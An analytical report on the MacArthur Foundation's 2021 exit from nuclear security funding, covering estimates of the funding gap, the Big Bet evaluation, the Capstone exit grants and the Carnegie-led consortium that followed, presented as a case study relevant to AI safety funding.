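# The MacArthur Foundation's exit from nuclear security and its lessons for AI safety funding

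## How large the nuclear security field was and how much money MacArthur took out

The John D. and Catherine T. MacArthur Foundation, a private American foundation, funded work to reduce the danger of nuclear weapons for about four decades. By the 2010s it was the largest private donor to that cause, or tied for the largest. At the end of 2020 it decided to stop. The nuclear security field consists here of the non-governmental groups, university centres and experts who work to reduce the risks of nuclear weapons and materials. It stood to lose between a third and almost half of its private income, depending on whose figures one uses. People who fund AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, have reason to study the case because their field depends even more heavily on one donor.

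### What private money pays for

Governments own the weapons and sign the treaties, so it is not obvious what a foundation can fund. In 2014 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that was looking into nuclear policy, spoke to Carl Robichaud, then a programme officer at the Carnegie Corporation of New York, another large foundation. *A conversation with Carl Robichaud on October 14, 2014* (2014) reports that Carnegie's funding included policy research, unofficial diplomacy, and the training of new experts.

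The research examines questions that defence ministries tend to consider only from their own side, such as whether a missile shield makes a country more willing to strike first, and how cyberweapons affect a rival's confidence that it could retaliate. Carnegie was also helping to fund work at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, on how the United States and Russia might lower the alert levels of their nuclear forces.

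Training mostly means fellowships and university posts. The Stanton Foundation specialises in these. Its staff said in the Wilson Center's *Interview with Erica Carere and Liz Allison* (2023) that they looked for universities and think tanks with enough senior experts to mentor young researchers.

Diplomats call talks between governments "track 1", talks between private citizens "track 2", and mixtures of the two "track 1.5". Private talks can continue when ministers cannot risk being seen negotiating. Robichaud gave the standard example in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Carl Robichaud on Reducing the Risks of Nuclear War*. In the 1980s, foundations paid for meetings between American and Soviet scientists. As the Soviet Union came apart, the Americans learned from their counterparts that guards and weapons scientists were going without pay, and that controls on fissile material (the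 uranium and plutonium needed for a bomb) were failing. Small pilot projects followed, and then a federal programme, Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction, which paid to secure the material and keep the scientists employed.

Robichaud told Open Philanthropy that without philanthropy this programme would have come much later, if at all. He named MacArthur, Carnegie and the Ford Foundation as the early backers. Robichaud is a grantmaker himself, however, and the credit is hard to divide. In a 2021 talk that 80,000 Hours (2022) published, Joan Rohlfing, president of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a large non-profit in the field, credited Carnegie's money and scholarship at Harvard. Valerie Chang, who ran MacArthur's nuclear programme in its last years, spoke of MacArthur's own grantees in Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*. These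 accounts are compatible, but they are not enough to determine what any one donor's money achieved.

Advocacy, a fourth use of private money, got the least. In 2014 Robichaud described the field as strong in research but weak in advocacy. He said that Carnegie, MacArthur and Stanton did not fund advocacy, but that the Ploughshares Fund, a smaller grantmaker in San Francisco, did, mainly on the Iran nuclear deal and the US nuclear budget. The Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks*, however, lists policy advocacy centres and grassroots projects among MacArthur's beneficiaries. These accounts can both be true if MacArthur paid for research and running costs at organisations that also campaigned.

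Robichaud's 2014 estimates put Carnegie's and MacArthur's giving to nuclear issues at about $10 million a year each. Ploughshares gave $4–5 million and spent a little more on its own operations. NTI had a budget of around $18 million but spent most of it on its own projects, so it should be counted separately from the grantmakers. Adding these figures together would be misleading because the same money can be counted twice. Ploughshares is both a funder and one of the recipients in the MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone's Final Grantees*.

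The field had already lost a big donor before MacArthur left. The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation opened a time-limited nuclear initiative in 2008 and made its last grants in 2014, according to ORS Impact's *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation's Nuclear Security Initiative* (2015). MacArthur's departure was the largest such loss in recent memory.

These sums are small. On Hear This Idea, Robichaud compared roughly $50 million a year of nuclear philanthropy with about $10 billion for climate change, which is 200 times as much, not 20 times as he said. Rohlfing put US federal spending on nuclear risk reduction at about $3 billion a year, about 60 times what all private donors gave together. The case for private money therefore rests on its independence. A foundation can pay people to question a policy the government has already adopted, or to talk to a country the government is not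 talking to.

Robichaud led Carnegie's nuclear grantmaking for more than a decade, left to travel for a year, and then joined Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors and makes grants, to help lead its new nuclear programme. He gives his fullest account of the field's money and MacArthur's exit in the Hear This Idea interview, whose host was his colleague at Longview. The Wilson Center's *Interview with Carl Robichaud* (2024), which dates from March 2023, covers his career as a grantmaker. His better-known appearances are mostly about nuclear weapons. In *The Doomsday Machine*, Harris (2023) discussed deterrence, proliferation and the war in Ukraine with him, and spent some time on what private citizens can do. The Future of Life Institute's *Carl Robichaud on Preventing Nuclear War* (2024) has no chapter on funding.

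### The order of the exit

The MacArthur Foundation had funded work on international security since the 1980s. The foundation's *Nuclear Challenges* puts its giving to nuclear security at $460 million over the three decades before 2015. When the foundation launched its new programme, it reported a similar total of more than $443 million in over 1,700 grants, but that total included grants for security in Asia, so not all of the earlier giving concerned nuclear weapons.

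In 2015 MacArthur folded its nuclear security work into a Big Bet, its name for a large, time-limited programme aimed at one ambitious goal. The goal here was to end the production and stockpiling of material that can fuel a weapon. Staff later wrote that they saw no "line of sight", or visible path, from the grants to that goal. Two of the programme's senior officers, Kalionzes and Schlater, date the decision to leave to the end of 2020. Inside Philanthropy's *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding* reports that MacArthur told its grantees by email in February 2021. *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity*, by Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater, gives the same month for the announcement.

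Other accounts give slightly different dates. The Arms Control Association wrote in July 2021 that the board had made its decision earlier that year, and some writers put the announcement in the summer, around when Politico covered it. The foundation's staff were in the best position to know, and the dates they give agree with one another.

MacArthur set aside $30 million for a final round of grants, called the Capstone, to ease its departure. It made its last grant decisions in June 2022, scheduled its last payments for the end of 2023, and planned to close the remaining projects and the programme itself in mid-2024. A grantee that heard the news in early 2021 could therefore still be spending MacArthur's money three years later. The foundation's exit can be dated from the decision, the last award or the last payment, but the last payment matters most to an organisation with a payroll.

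### How much money left

Estimates of the loss differ mostly because they cover different years and count different money. Estimates of MacArthur's giving in a single year are $10 million, $15 million or $20 million. Estimates of funding for the whole field are $47 million or $85 million, and MacArthur's share is put at 32%, 45% or "about half".

The estimates of MacArthur's annual giving very probably differ only because they cover different periods. Robichaud's $10 million is for 2014, before the Big Bet. The foundation then gave $100 million, or just over, between 2015 and 2020. That is a little under $17 million a year over six calendar years, while dividing by five gives Inside Philanthropy's "around $20 million". *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma 2022) gives an average of $15 million a year for 2014 to 2020. Alexandra Toma ran the Peace and Security Funders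 Group, an association of more than 50 donors that keeps a database of grants. Adding Robichaud's $10 million for 2014 to the later $100 million and dividing by seven gives $15.7 million, which is close to her figure.

Toma estimated from the same database that private philanthropy gave the whole field about $47 million a year. Robichaud's figure of $50 million came from a report by the same funders' group, so it is not an independent estimate. By Toma's numbers, MacArthur, the largest donor, supplied about $15 million a year, or 32% of the total. This share is one measure of how concentrated the field's funding was.

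The 45% figure is harder to reconcile with the others. Rohlfing, who attributed it to MacArthur's own analysis, said in October 2021 that the exit was cutting donors' funding for the field, roughly $85 million a year, by 45%. But 45% of $85 million is $38 million, about twice what MacArthur gave in an average year. The $85 million doesn't fit with the other figures, whereas the percentage does, since $20 million out of $47 million is 43%.

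Year-by-year totals offer a possible explanation. A question on the forecasting site Manifold, *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, reproduces them from the funders' group's public map:

| Year | Private funding for nuclear issues |
|---|---|
| 2016 | $45.9 million |
| 2017 | $72.9 million |
| 2018 | $83.7 million |
| 2019 | $49.8 million |
| 2020 | $33.5 million |
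| 2021 | $27.2 million |

The total for 2018 is close to Rohlfing's $85 million. If the map counts multi-year grants in full in the year they were awarded, a single year with many awards would produce such a peak, and MacArthur could have accounted for 45% of the money awarded that year without ever spending $38 million in twelve months. This is a guess, but it would reconcile the two numbers.

The same table is a reason for caution about the $47 million, because private funding for the field was not steady. It almost doubled in two years, then fell by more than half by 2020, while MacArthur was still a full-time funder. Some of the later drop may only reflect grants that donors had not yet reported when the figures were copied. If the drop is real, the field was already in decline before the exit took effect, and an average that includes 2017 and 2018 overstates how much funding it had at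 that point.

Estimates of what remained differ because one includes expected grants from Longview. Christian Ruhl, a researcher at Founders Pledge, which advises donors, told 80,000 Hours that funding would fall by $15 million, from about $47 million a year to about $32 million. Toma added the $10 million a year that Longview expected to give, so her figure is $42 million, about $5 million below the level before the exit.

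Ruhl's subtraction is the better estimate of how much money MacArthur took out. In June 2022, Toma forecast how much would still be missing after replacement funding from other donors. Her stated uncertainties included whether Longview's giving would grow and whether the other large funders would stay. Her $5 million gap holds only if Longview gave what it expected to and no other large funder left.

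She also expected the fall to come late. The Capstone would pay out around $10 million a year until 2023, and Longview would start up in the meantime, so total funding would hardly change at first. The funding cliff, the sudden drop after a major funder stops giving, would therefore have two steps. MacArthur's giving would fall from about $15 million a year to $10 million when the Big Bet gave way to the Capstone, then from $10 million to nothing after the last payments. The second, larger drop came about three years after the decision.

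Everyone quoted here raises or directs money for nuclear work, or advises people who do, and so has some interest in the shortfall looking large. Toma, to her credit, published the smallest estimate. But she thought the field had too little money even with MacArthur in it, and she predicted a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain". According to Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*, one funding round drew nearly 500 applications, and the fund awarded $5.4 million out of more than $68 million in promising proposals. This gives some idea of the unmet demand. Applicants ask for more than they expect to get, so the $68 million doesn't measure what the field could spend well, but a gap of $5 million looks modest beside it.

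The loss was uneven. Toma mapped the grants made between 2014 and 2020 and found that MacArthur funded several of the field's largest organisations, as well as a number of groups that had few other major funders. MacArthur supplied a third of the field's money, but its exit could take away most of the funding of any one of those groups.

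## Why MacArthur left, and whether its reasons were good

MacArthur's public explanation for leaving was short. Its grantees had done useful work, but Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater wrote that staff could not see how the programme would reach its goals "within the Big Bet's timeframe". The foundation had good evidence that it would miss its goal, but it has said much less about why that meant leaving the field. Much of the argument about the exit comes from treating the conclusion that the programme would fall short and the choice to leave the field as a single decision.

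### The goal and its deadline

When Julia Stasch became MacArthur's president in 2014, she inherited 18 programmes. According to Inside Philanthropy, she closed many areas of work and concentrated the money in Big Bets. The foundation's stated goal for the nuclear bet was "to eliminate stockpiles of weapons-useable material", meaning highly enriched uranium and plutonium. Its milestones were a stronger and more stable "nuclear regime" (the treaties, institutions and shared rules that restrain nuclear weapons) by 2025 and a negotiated agreement between governments on the material by 2030.

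The Arms Control Association, one of the grantees, describes the goal differently, saying MacArthur meant "to end production and eliminate the stockpiles of weapons-usable material" by 2025. Nobody could have eliminated the world's stockpiles in ten years, whereas building a stronger treaty regime by 2025 was only ambitious. The foundation and its evaluators both give 2025 for the regime and 2030 for the agreement, so this report uses those dates.

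MacArthur was far from its goal under either wording. In *2020 Evaluation & Learning Synthesis*, Gienapp, Chew and colleagues (2020) estimated that the world had about 1,370 tonnes of highly enriched uranium in 2015 and 1,315 tonnes in 2019, a fall well within the margin of error. Plutonium rose from 505 tonnes to 520. The evaluators found no sign that the grants had contributed to either change.

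The deadline itself is defensible. John Palfrey, who succeeded Stasch in 2019, told Inside Philanthropy that a foundation must end programmes to change with the times and support different grantees. A donor that renews everything will eventually have no money for a new problem, and a date fixed in advance makes it easier to stop funding people the staff know and like. MacArthur also applied the rule beyond nuclear security, scheduling an end for its Big Bets on Nigeria, criminal justice and climate.

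Even so, John Tierney, who runs the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, another grantee, said he had not expected the exit and doubted that anyone in the field had. MacArthur had funded nuclear work under various programme names since the 1980s, so grantees had some reason to think the deadline applied to the strategy and that the money would continue.

### What the evaluators found

Gienapp and her colleagues worked for ORS Impact, the firm that had earlier reviewed the Hewlett Foundation's nuclear initiative. MacArthur hired the firm in November 2017. Its 2020 report covers 228 grants to 88 organisations, worth $100.8 million. According to the MacArthur Foundation, the firm examined whether progress so far showed a credible path to the 2025 and 2030 goals, whether the theory behind the programme was sound, and whether outside conditions still offered opportunities for progress.

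The MacArthur Foundation (2021) describes the methods in an annex. Between May 2019 and May 2020 the evaluators held 146 interviews: 87 with grantees, 14 with fellows whom MacArthur paid to work in congressional offices, 21 with officials and 24 with outside experts. They also ran surveys and focus groups, and commissioned an analysis of tweets by members of Congress and a scorecard of the members' votes and bills.

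More than two-thirds of the interviews were with MacArthur grantees, who the evaluators acknowledge in the annex had a motive to overstate their influence. Grantees also suggested most of the officials interviewed. These biases favour the grantees, which makes the evaluators' positive findings somewhat less credible and their negative findings more so.

The evaluators sorted gains into palliative ones, which slow a decline, stabilising ones, which halt it, and transformative ones, which improve the situation. They judged the efforts to date "mostly palliative". Grantees had kept unofficial talks going with Russia, Iran and North Korea and had given officials credible proposals. Over the same years, the United States left the Iran nuclear deal, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty and the Treaty on Open Skies. The evaluators considered the regime much weaker in 2020 than when the bet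 began.

The results on nuclear material were more concrete:

- The US Energy Department was building a plant in South Carolina to turn surplus weapons plutonium into reactor fuel. Grantees argued for years that the plant was risky and wasteful, and the government closed the project in 2018.
- From 2016 Congress paid for research into submarine reactors that run on low-enriched uranium, which is unsuitable for bombs. It gave $5 million a year at first and $10 million in 2019.
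- Japan's government accepted in 2018 that it should reduce its plutonium stockpile, and its Atomic Energy Commission adopted some of a grantee's recommendations.
- In Finland a grantee worked with the nuclear regulator on a tamper-proof way to keep track of buried nuclear waste.

Officials or congressional staff confirmed that the grantees had influence in the first three cases, but this does not establish how much. The expected cost of the South Carolina plant had grown from $1.5 billion to $30 billion by 2014, so the government might well have cancelled it without them. After cancelling it, the government planned to use the site to make plutonium cores for bombs. Gienapp and colleagues could not say how such national successes would lead to a global agreement, and they saw no clear path to either the 2025 or the 2030 milestone.

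But they did not advise MacArthur to leave. They saw no clear path to the 2025 milestone unless conditions improved and the foundation changed its strategy. They proposed changes including better coordination among grantees, some effort to build public pressure alongside the work with officials, and a clearer account of what a "stable" regime would be. They ended by describing MacArthur as well placed to keep investing.

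The evaluators also found faults in how MacArthur had designed its strategy. After Donald Trump's election in 2016, the board moved money towards protecting existing agreements. That work was likely to ease the problem rather than solve it, yet MacArthur kept the same goals and dates. Several grantees told the evaluators that they had known little about the strategy or its goal when they received their grants. In its summary, MacArthur warns that the evaluation did not assess the wider field, and that reading it as if it did "is a misuse of this report".

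### Credit for slowing a decline

Carl Robichaud said on Hear This Idea that MacArthur ended the programme because it did not meet the board's framework, not because it wasn't working. He called the decision "curious", since the evaluators had found significant impact. MacArthur's summary of the findings also describes the impact as significant, but the evaluators' own conclusions are less positive. Robichaud's point about the framework is well supported, but he somewhat overstates the impact.

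His argument about measurement is more important, because it would hold even if the evaluation had been less favorable. A funder that starts something good, or speeds up a good trend, can point to the improvement and take credit for it, but one that slows a bad trend has no improvement to show, since the world still gets worse while it is paying. The grants should be judged by their counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without them, but nobody can observe what would have happened without them.

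Some invented numbers show the difficulty. Suppose that the figures below are the yearly risk of nuclear war.

| Invented case | Risk at the start | Risk at the end, with grants | Risk at the end, without grants | Change the board sees | Risk averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grants slow a bad trend | 1% | 2% | 3% | Up 1 point | 1 point |
| Grants speed up a good trend | 3% | 1% | 2% | Down 2 points | 1 point |
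| Grants achieve nothing | 1% | 2% | 2% | Up 1 point | None |

In the first case, the risk doubles during the funding, but it is a third lower than it would have been without the grants. These grants do exactly as much good as those in the second case, which speed up an existing improvement, but a board that compares only the risk at the start and end will close the first programme and celebrate the second.

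The table also shows that, to the board, grants slowing a bad trend look the same as grants achieving nothing. Anyone running a useless programme in a worsening world can therefore claim that things would have been worse without it. Robichaud's point removes one reason to think that MacArthur's grants failed, but it is not evidence that they succeeded.

Separating the two requires evidence much more closely tied to the grant than the level of nuclear risk. This could be an official who owes the grantee nothing saying what changed a decision, a grantee's wording appearing in a law, or, best of all, a comparison with similar people who got no help. The evaluators had a little of each. Senators who had hosted a MacArthur-funded fellow introduced 13 of the 15 nuclear bills in the Senate in the most recent Congress. But senators who already care about nuclear policy are the most likely to want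 a fellow, and the evaluators admitted that they couldn't tell how much the fellows had contributed. If more offices wanted fellows than could have them, a lottery among those offices would have given much better evidence of the fellows' effect.

The evidence is thinnest for the diplomacy, where Robichaud's argument matters most. A representative of US Strategic Command, which controls American nuclear forces, asked for one of the unofficial US–Russian dialogues, so at least one official there thought it was worth having. After the United States left the Iran deal in 2018, grantees tried to keep European governments committed to it. One of them said MacArthur had understood that "a slow death" of the deal was better than a quick one. That may be true, but nobody has estimated how much the grantees' work slowed the deal's collapse.

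Part of the trouble is that the evidence for foundations' influence on policy is often fragmentary, according to the Wilson Center. It cites a study of Hewlett's nuclear initiative that recommends looking beyond narrow policy measures to factors such as the quality of the research. That is reasonable advice for judging a grantee's competence, but it doesn't solve the problem in the table, because a programme can produce excellent research without changing anything.

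### How much Nunn-Lugar owes to philanthropy

The best evidence that grants of this kind can work is the Nunn-Lugar programme, which began about 30 years before the evaluation and grew out of foundation-funded exchanges between American and Soviet scientists. Robichaud called it one of the most successful US security programmes ever, dollar for dollar. Few weapons scientists went to work for other countries, and the only known thefts of material were minor. He conceded that some parts did better than others. For example, the schemes to move weapons scientists into civilian careers reached many people but found new jobs for few.

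*Reflecting on the Origins and Successes of Our Nuclear Grantmaking* gives the foundation's side. In it, Kennette Benedict, who ran MacArthur's peace and security programme from 1991 to 2005, talks with two of the foundation's staff, Platz and Schlater. MacArthur funded work by John Steinbruner, Janne Nolan, Ash Carter and William Perry on "cooperative security", the idea that solving shared problems makes rivals safer than threatening each other does. Experts supported by MacArthur then discussed the idea with Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar at a gathering that Benedict dates to around 1992.

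But President George H. W. Bush had signed the Nunn-Lugar Act in December 1991, so either Benedict's date is slightly wrong or the meeting influenced a programme that already existed. She credits the programme with deactivating more than 28,000 warheads in Russia and 13,000 in the United States, but Nunn-Lugar money went to the former Soviet states, and arms control treaties led to many of the cuts on both sides.

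Krepon gives a similar account of the ideas in *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet*. He writes that there was no plan for loose Soviet weapons until experts at Harvard, Stanford and Brookings devised one, and that MacArthur and Carnegie were the main backers of such work. *Nunn-Lugar Report* (Soskis, 2013), published by Open Philanthropy, examines philanthropy's role in the Nunn-Lugar law. Soskis found the recollections of people involved, a dissertation and a National Defense University case study most helpful, and his foundation documents came mostly from Carnegie. The record therefore relies heavily on people and institutions with reason to describe their own role favorably.

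The foundations deserve credit for a good part of the programme's speed and much less of its scale. The Soviet collapse created the opportunity, two senators took the political risk, and taxpayers paid. The foundations seem to have provided a plan and a set of trusted contacts before the government knew it needed either. On Robichaud's account, the scientists' exchanges raised the alarm about a danger the US government had not yet recognised. Without that warning, help would probably have come later, and even a delay of a year or two would have been serious when the guards were going unpaid.

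Nunn-Lugar also fits what the evaluators found decades later. Gienapp and colleagues concluded that grantees could use opportunities to change policy but could not reliably create them or make them last. In the early 1980s MacArthur paid for fellowships because board member Jerry Wiesner wanted young scholars who would ask established ones "rude questions". A reviewer in 1989 would have found fellowships and books, but no clear way for them to make a Soviet warehouse safer.

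If a large opening came once every 20 years on average (another invented number), a five-year review period would have only a little over a one in five chance of including one. This is a good argument for paying people steadily so that they are ready, and against a time-limited bet. But it has the same weakness as the argument about averted harm, because a funder can wait for an opening indefinitely.

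### The case that MacArthur was right to go

SoGive, a group that analyses charities for donors, consulted experts when it was considering whether to help fill the funding gap MacArthur left. Most favoured new funding, but several of them worked for organisations that depended on such funding. A minority thought MacArthur had left for good reasons, after spending a great deal for too little impact. In their view, some "creative destruction" might help by making room for new approaches. These were outsiders' opinions, and SoGive did not establish whether MacArthur shared them.

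The evaluation gives the sceptics some support. Grantees seldom coordinated closely, pursued many different aims, and usually reached mid-level officials rather than the leaders who make nuclear decisions. But Gienapp and colleagues thought scarce funding was partly to blame, since groups competing for a handful of funders may fear that working together will lose them money. Removing the largest funder makes that problem worse. It also does the most harm to the groups that relied most on MacArthur, which aren't necessarily those with the weakest ideas. And the judgement of "too little impact" applies to about five years of a bet on weapons material, not to the decades of grants before it.

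Another objection is that private money hardly matters here. Rohlfing estimated that the US federal government spent about $3 billion a year on reducing nuclear risk. MacArthur's roughly $15 million is about half of 1% of that, too little for its loss to make an additional dollar much more valuable.

Robichaud replies that independent groups can do what officials cannot. He said Soviet laboratory directors would speak to American scientists but would not have opened their doors to the State Department or the CIA. Similarly, when official relations with Iran were very poor, unofficial meetings with Iranians helped to identify what a nuclear deal might look like. I think the federal budget is therefore the wrong total to compare with foundation spending, because governments and foundations pay for different things. That still leaves open whether any particular grant is worth making.

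### New leaders and a decision the evaluation did not cover

Joan Rohlfing of the Nuclear Threat Initiative noted that the decision coincided with a change of leadership at MacArthur. The new president was reviewing the foundation's priorities, and the nuclear programme's head had left. Rohlfing thought the board's knowledge of nuclear issues had faded since the Cold War. By mid-2020, she said, nobody at MacArthur was left to argue for the nuclear grants, and the foundation preferred climate and social justice.

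The timing fits the explanation that new leadership led to the exit. Palfrey became president in 2019, and Emma Belcher, who had led the nuclear programme for most of a decade, moved to the Ploughshares Fund in 2020. MacArthur told its grantees of the decision in February 2021. Still, Rohlfing said she could not speak for the foundation, and her organisation had an interest in the funding continuing. The time limit was set before Palfrey became president, and the criminal justice and climate bets were also due to end. New leadership better explains why MacArthur did not start another nuclear programme than why it ended this one.

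Rohlfing and the Arms Control Association both asked why the foundation didn't choose a nuclear goal it could reach. Palfrey's remark about making room for other grantees comes closest to an answer. That reason is legitimate, but it concerns what else MacArthur wanted to do with its money, and the evaluators had not compared nuclear grants with anything else. Palfrey even told Inside Philanthropy that he expected MacArthur to remain in climate after 2026 with a different strategy, and that the same was true of peace and security. Another donor considering nuclear grants should read the evaluation closely and give little weight to MacArthur's departure itself.

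## What happened to the organisations and people it had funded

MacArthur spent its last $30 million or so on the Capstone, a programme with aims besides easing the foundation's departure. According to the MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024), nearly $26 million of this went to four "pillars". The last column below gives the evaluators' rating of each pillar's progress, which could be none, some, mixed or good, from lowest to highest.

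| Pillar | Aim | Amount | Grantees | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cultivate | Bring new people and organisations into the field | $5.5 million | 13 | Mixed |
| Innovate | Challenge the prevailing theory of nuclear deterrence | $4.3 million | 5 | Some |
| Lead | Limit the security risks of expanding nuclear power as a climate measure | $3.1 million | 5 | Some |
| Preserve | Give flexible support to the field's anchor organisations | $12.8 million | 10 | Good |

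Preserve was an exit grant in the usual sense. Ten established organisations shared $12.8 million in general operating support, which they could spend on anything, including salaries and rent. They received an average of just over $400,000 each per year for three years. Inside Philanthropy named the Stimson Center, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies among the first six recipients.

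The other half of the pillar money mostly paid for new work. Girl Security was among the groups funded to bring in newcomers, and Chatham House, a British think tank, was among those questioning deterrence, the idea that the threat of retaliation keeps the peace. There is a case for this, since a departing funder has one last chance to change a field it considers stale. But new projects need a second grant more than old projects do, and MacArthur would not be there to make it. The evaluators noted that two years was little time to produce much rigorous research, and the Innovate grantees were still working on theirs.

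Many former grantees probably got no exit grant. The Big Bet's evaluation covered 88 organisations, and the four pillars had 33 grantees. Even if all 33 were among those 88, along with five organisations that received money later, the other 50 would have received no pillar grant. Some of them may have shared in the about $4 million that MacArthur gave outside the pillars, and others may only ever have had one small grant.

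### What the evaluators heard

Between December 2022 and July 2024, the evaluators held 62 interviews with 68 people. Thirty-two of the interviews were with grantees, and the other 30 were with outsiders, such as nuclear experts and other funders.

All the Preserve grantees had taken steps to raise money elsewhere. Nearly half, presumably four of the ten, had found "some form or amount" of replacement funding, which could mean one small grant. Most doubted they could carry on as before, whether or not they had found new money. A couple thought their organisation or the whole field was in crisis, and a couple felt confident.

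Oddly, this was the Capstone's highest-rated result. The evaluators measured progress against the goals as MacArthur's staff had written them, and Preserve's goal was to offer flexible support, which the foundation largely achieved by paying the grants. Preserve looks much less successful if judged by whether the anchor organisations could replace the money.

MacArthur commissioned this evaluation too, and its grantees again had a motive to overstate their success. They also had a reason to describe their finances as precarious, so their answers could be biased in either direction. More seriously, the evaluation had no comparison group of similar organisations that MacArthur had dropped without a Capstone grant, so the grantees that found new money might have found it without that grant. The interviews also ended only about seven months after the last scheduled payments, too early to learn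 which organisations would survive.

The Cultivate grantees reported 63 policies and practices on diversity, equity and inclusion, 33 of which they had started during the Capstone. Several described alumni who had published articles or spoken at events. But a few grantees said that women and people of colour who had recently entered the field were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions. This is an impression rather than a count, but if it is right, the design had a serious fault, because MacArthur was recruiting people into a field while withdrawing the money for their next job.

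### The forecast of a brain drain

Toma had forecast a "massive, potentially irreversible" brain drain with "very high confidence". She also warned that funding totals for the field were misleading on their own, because some groups on her grant map had few major backers besides MacArthur.

A field-wide funding total doesn't show how much each group depends on one funder. In an invented example, MacArthur gives $500,000 a year to each of two groups, one with a budget of $2.5 million and the other with a budget of $600,000. When it leaves, the first group loses a fifth of its income and can make cuts. The second loses five-sixths and probably closes. If a new donor then gives $1 million to a third group, the total recovers but neither of the first two groups is helped.

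Toma's estimate of a $5 million gap subtracts Longview's expected giving from MacArthur's, which could understate the loss to the groups that MacArthur had funded. Unless Longview chose the same grantees, those groups would lose $15 million a year while other groups gained $10 million.

Most of the $10 million never arrived, because Longview had been counting on the Future Fund, a grantmaker backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in November 2022. Longview's nuclear programme had only about $500,000 to give in 2023. If that figure replaces the $10 million in Toma's calculation, the gap grows to more than $14 million a year.

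### Who pays now

The most visible new money comes from a group of funders led by Carnegie. Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025) named Longview, Founders Pledge and PAX sapiens as the other backers and reported a commitment of $10.2 million over two years. That is about $5 million a year, a third of what MacArthur used to give. Open Nuclear Network's *PAX sapiens joins new philanthropic consortium to reduce nuclear risks* adds an anonymous donor to the list and says that Carnegie coordinates while each funder chooses its own grants. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Call for proposals to reduce nuclear risks* (2026) records that a Swedish foundation joined before the second call for proposals in April 2026.

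The consortium made its first awards in January 2026. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) lists the 12 projects that shared $5.44 million in this heavily oversubscribed round. Longview supplied only part of the money. On the same day, Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2026) announced 20 of Carnegie's own grants, eight of which, worth just under $3 million, were its contributions to the consortium's projects. Counting those eight grants once, the two announcements total about $10.7 million.

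This also means that more than half of the consortium's first round came from a foundation that had been funding nuclear work since 1983. The other members together gave about $2.5 million. Longview backed ten of the 12 projects, but its share was at most that $2.5 million, far less than the $10 million a year it had expected to give in 2022. It may have made other grants outside the consortium.

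The new money also comes with more conditions than the old. In its *Second Call for Proposals* (2026), Carnegie Corporation of New York asks for projects with "a clear, plausible link" between the proposed activities and lower risk, which is close to the "line of sight" that MacArthur's staff had looked for and not found. The first-round winners include a study of whether inspectors could detect nuclear warheads in orbit and an estimate of China's nuclear programme. These may be good projects, but grants for them do not cover an anchor organisation's running costs. Of the Capstone grantees that Inside Philanthropy named in 2022, only the Council on Strategic Risks won an award in its own name, and Middlebury is a partner in another.

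Emma Belcher, who had left MacArthur to lead Ploughshares, criticised this style of giving in the Wilson Center's *Interview with Emma Belcher* (2023). She said funders wanted measurable short-term results, which favoured small projects over the larger questions. She also considered their reluctance to give general operating support a failure of philanthropy.

Carnegie is now the largest private funder in the field. It has given about $180 million since 1983, less than half of what MacArthur says it gave in the three decades before 2015. Ploughshares still makes grants. Kindora's *Core Support (Funding Portfolio)*, which draws on tax filings, shows repeat support from Ploughshares for the Arms Control Association and the Union of Concerned Scientists in 2023 and 2024. In Ploughshares' *Steadfast in a Fractured World* (2025), Belcher calls funding for the field "dangerously low relative to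 the risks". The Skoll Foundation told Inside Philanthropy in early 2024 that it had no plans to change its nuclear giving.

Carl Robichaud directs the nuclear weapons policy programme at Longview Philanthropy and manages its nuclear fund with Matthew Gentzel, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. The fund pays for policy research, unofficial talks between major powers, and training for technical experts who may go into government. Robichaud's profile on the Effective Altruism Forum still lists him as an adviser who will join Longview full time "in September", so it predates his start in the job in 2022.

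### Which losses trace to MacArthur

MacArthur's exit plainly caused the loss of flexible money at the anchor organisations. The harm varied by organisation, as Toma's map would suggest. In Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down*, Rachel Bronson of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists called the exit disruptive, while John Tierney said that the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation was "very stable" and would adjust. Organisations that had already closed, or expected to, might have described the effects differently.

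The effect of MacArthur's exit on Global Zero, which campaigned for the abolition of nuclear weapons, is harder to judge. Global Zero merged with another group, Beyond the Bomb, and has since suspended its operations after a year of what it called "financial uncertainty and stress". It said in *Consolidation and Redesign* that MacArthur's decision had reinforced the need for a new approach. But its leaders had begun planning in 2020, before grantees knew of the exit, and they also cited the death of a co-founder, Bruce Blair, and a report on bad working conditions in the field. They said MacArthur had provided more than half of the field's money, far above Toma's figure of about a third.

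Global Zero may never have depended on MacArthur. Belcher said that the foundation didn't usually fund activist groups because Ploughshares did, and the tax filings show that Ploughshares supported Global Zero Action in 2023 and 2024. The exit could still have hurt Global Zero indirectly, since MacArthur's former grantees were now approaching the same few donors.

The departure of newcomers also has a cause that predates MacArthur's exit. The report on working conditions came from N Square, an innovation fund that MacArthur, Carnegie, Ploughshares and others had set up. Its staff interviewed more than 70 people in Washington and published the results in December 2019, over a year before MacArthur told its grantees that it was leaving. Belcher said the report described a toxic environment, particularly for younger women and people of colour, and that the field was losing people because of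 it. MacArthur's exit probably made these losses worse.

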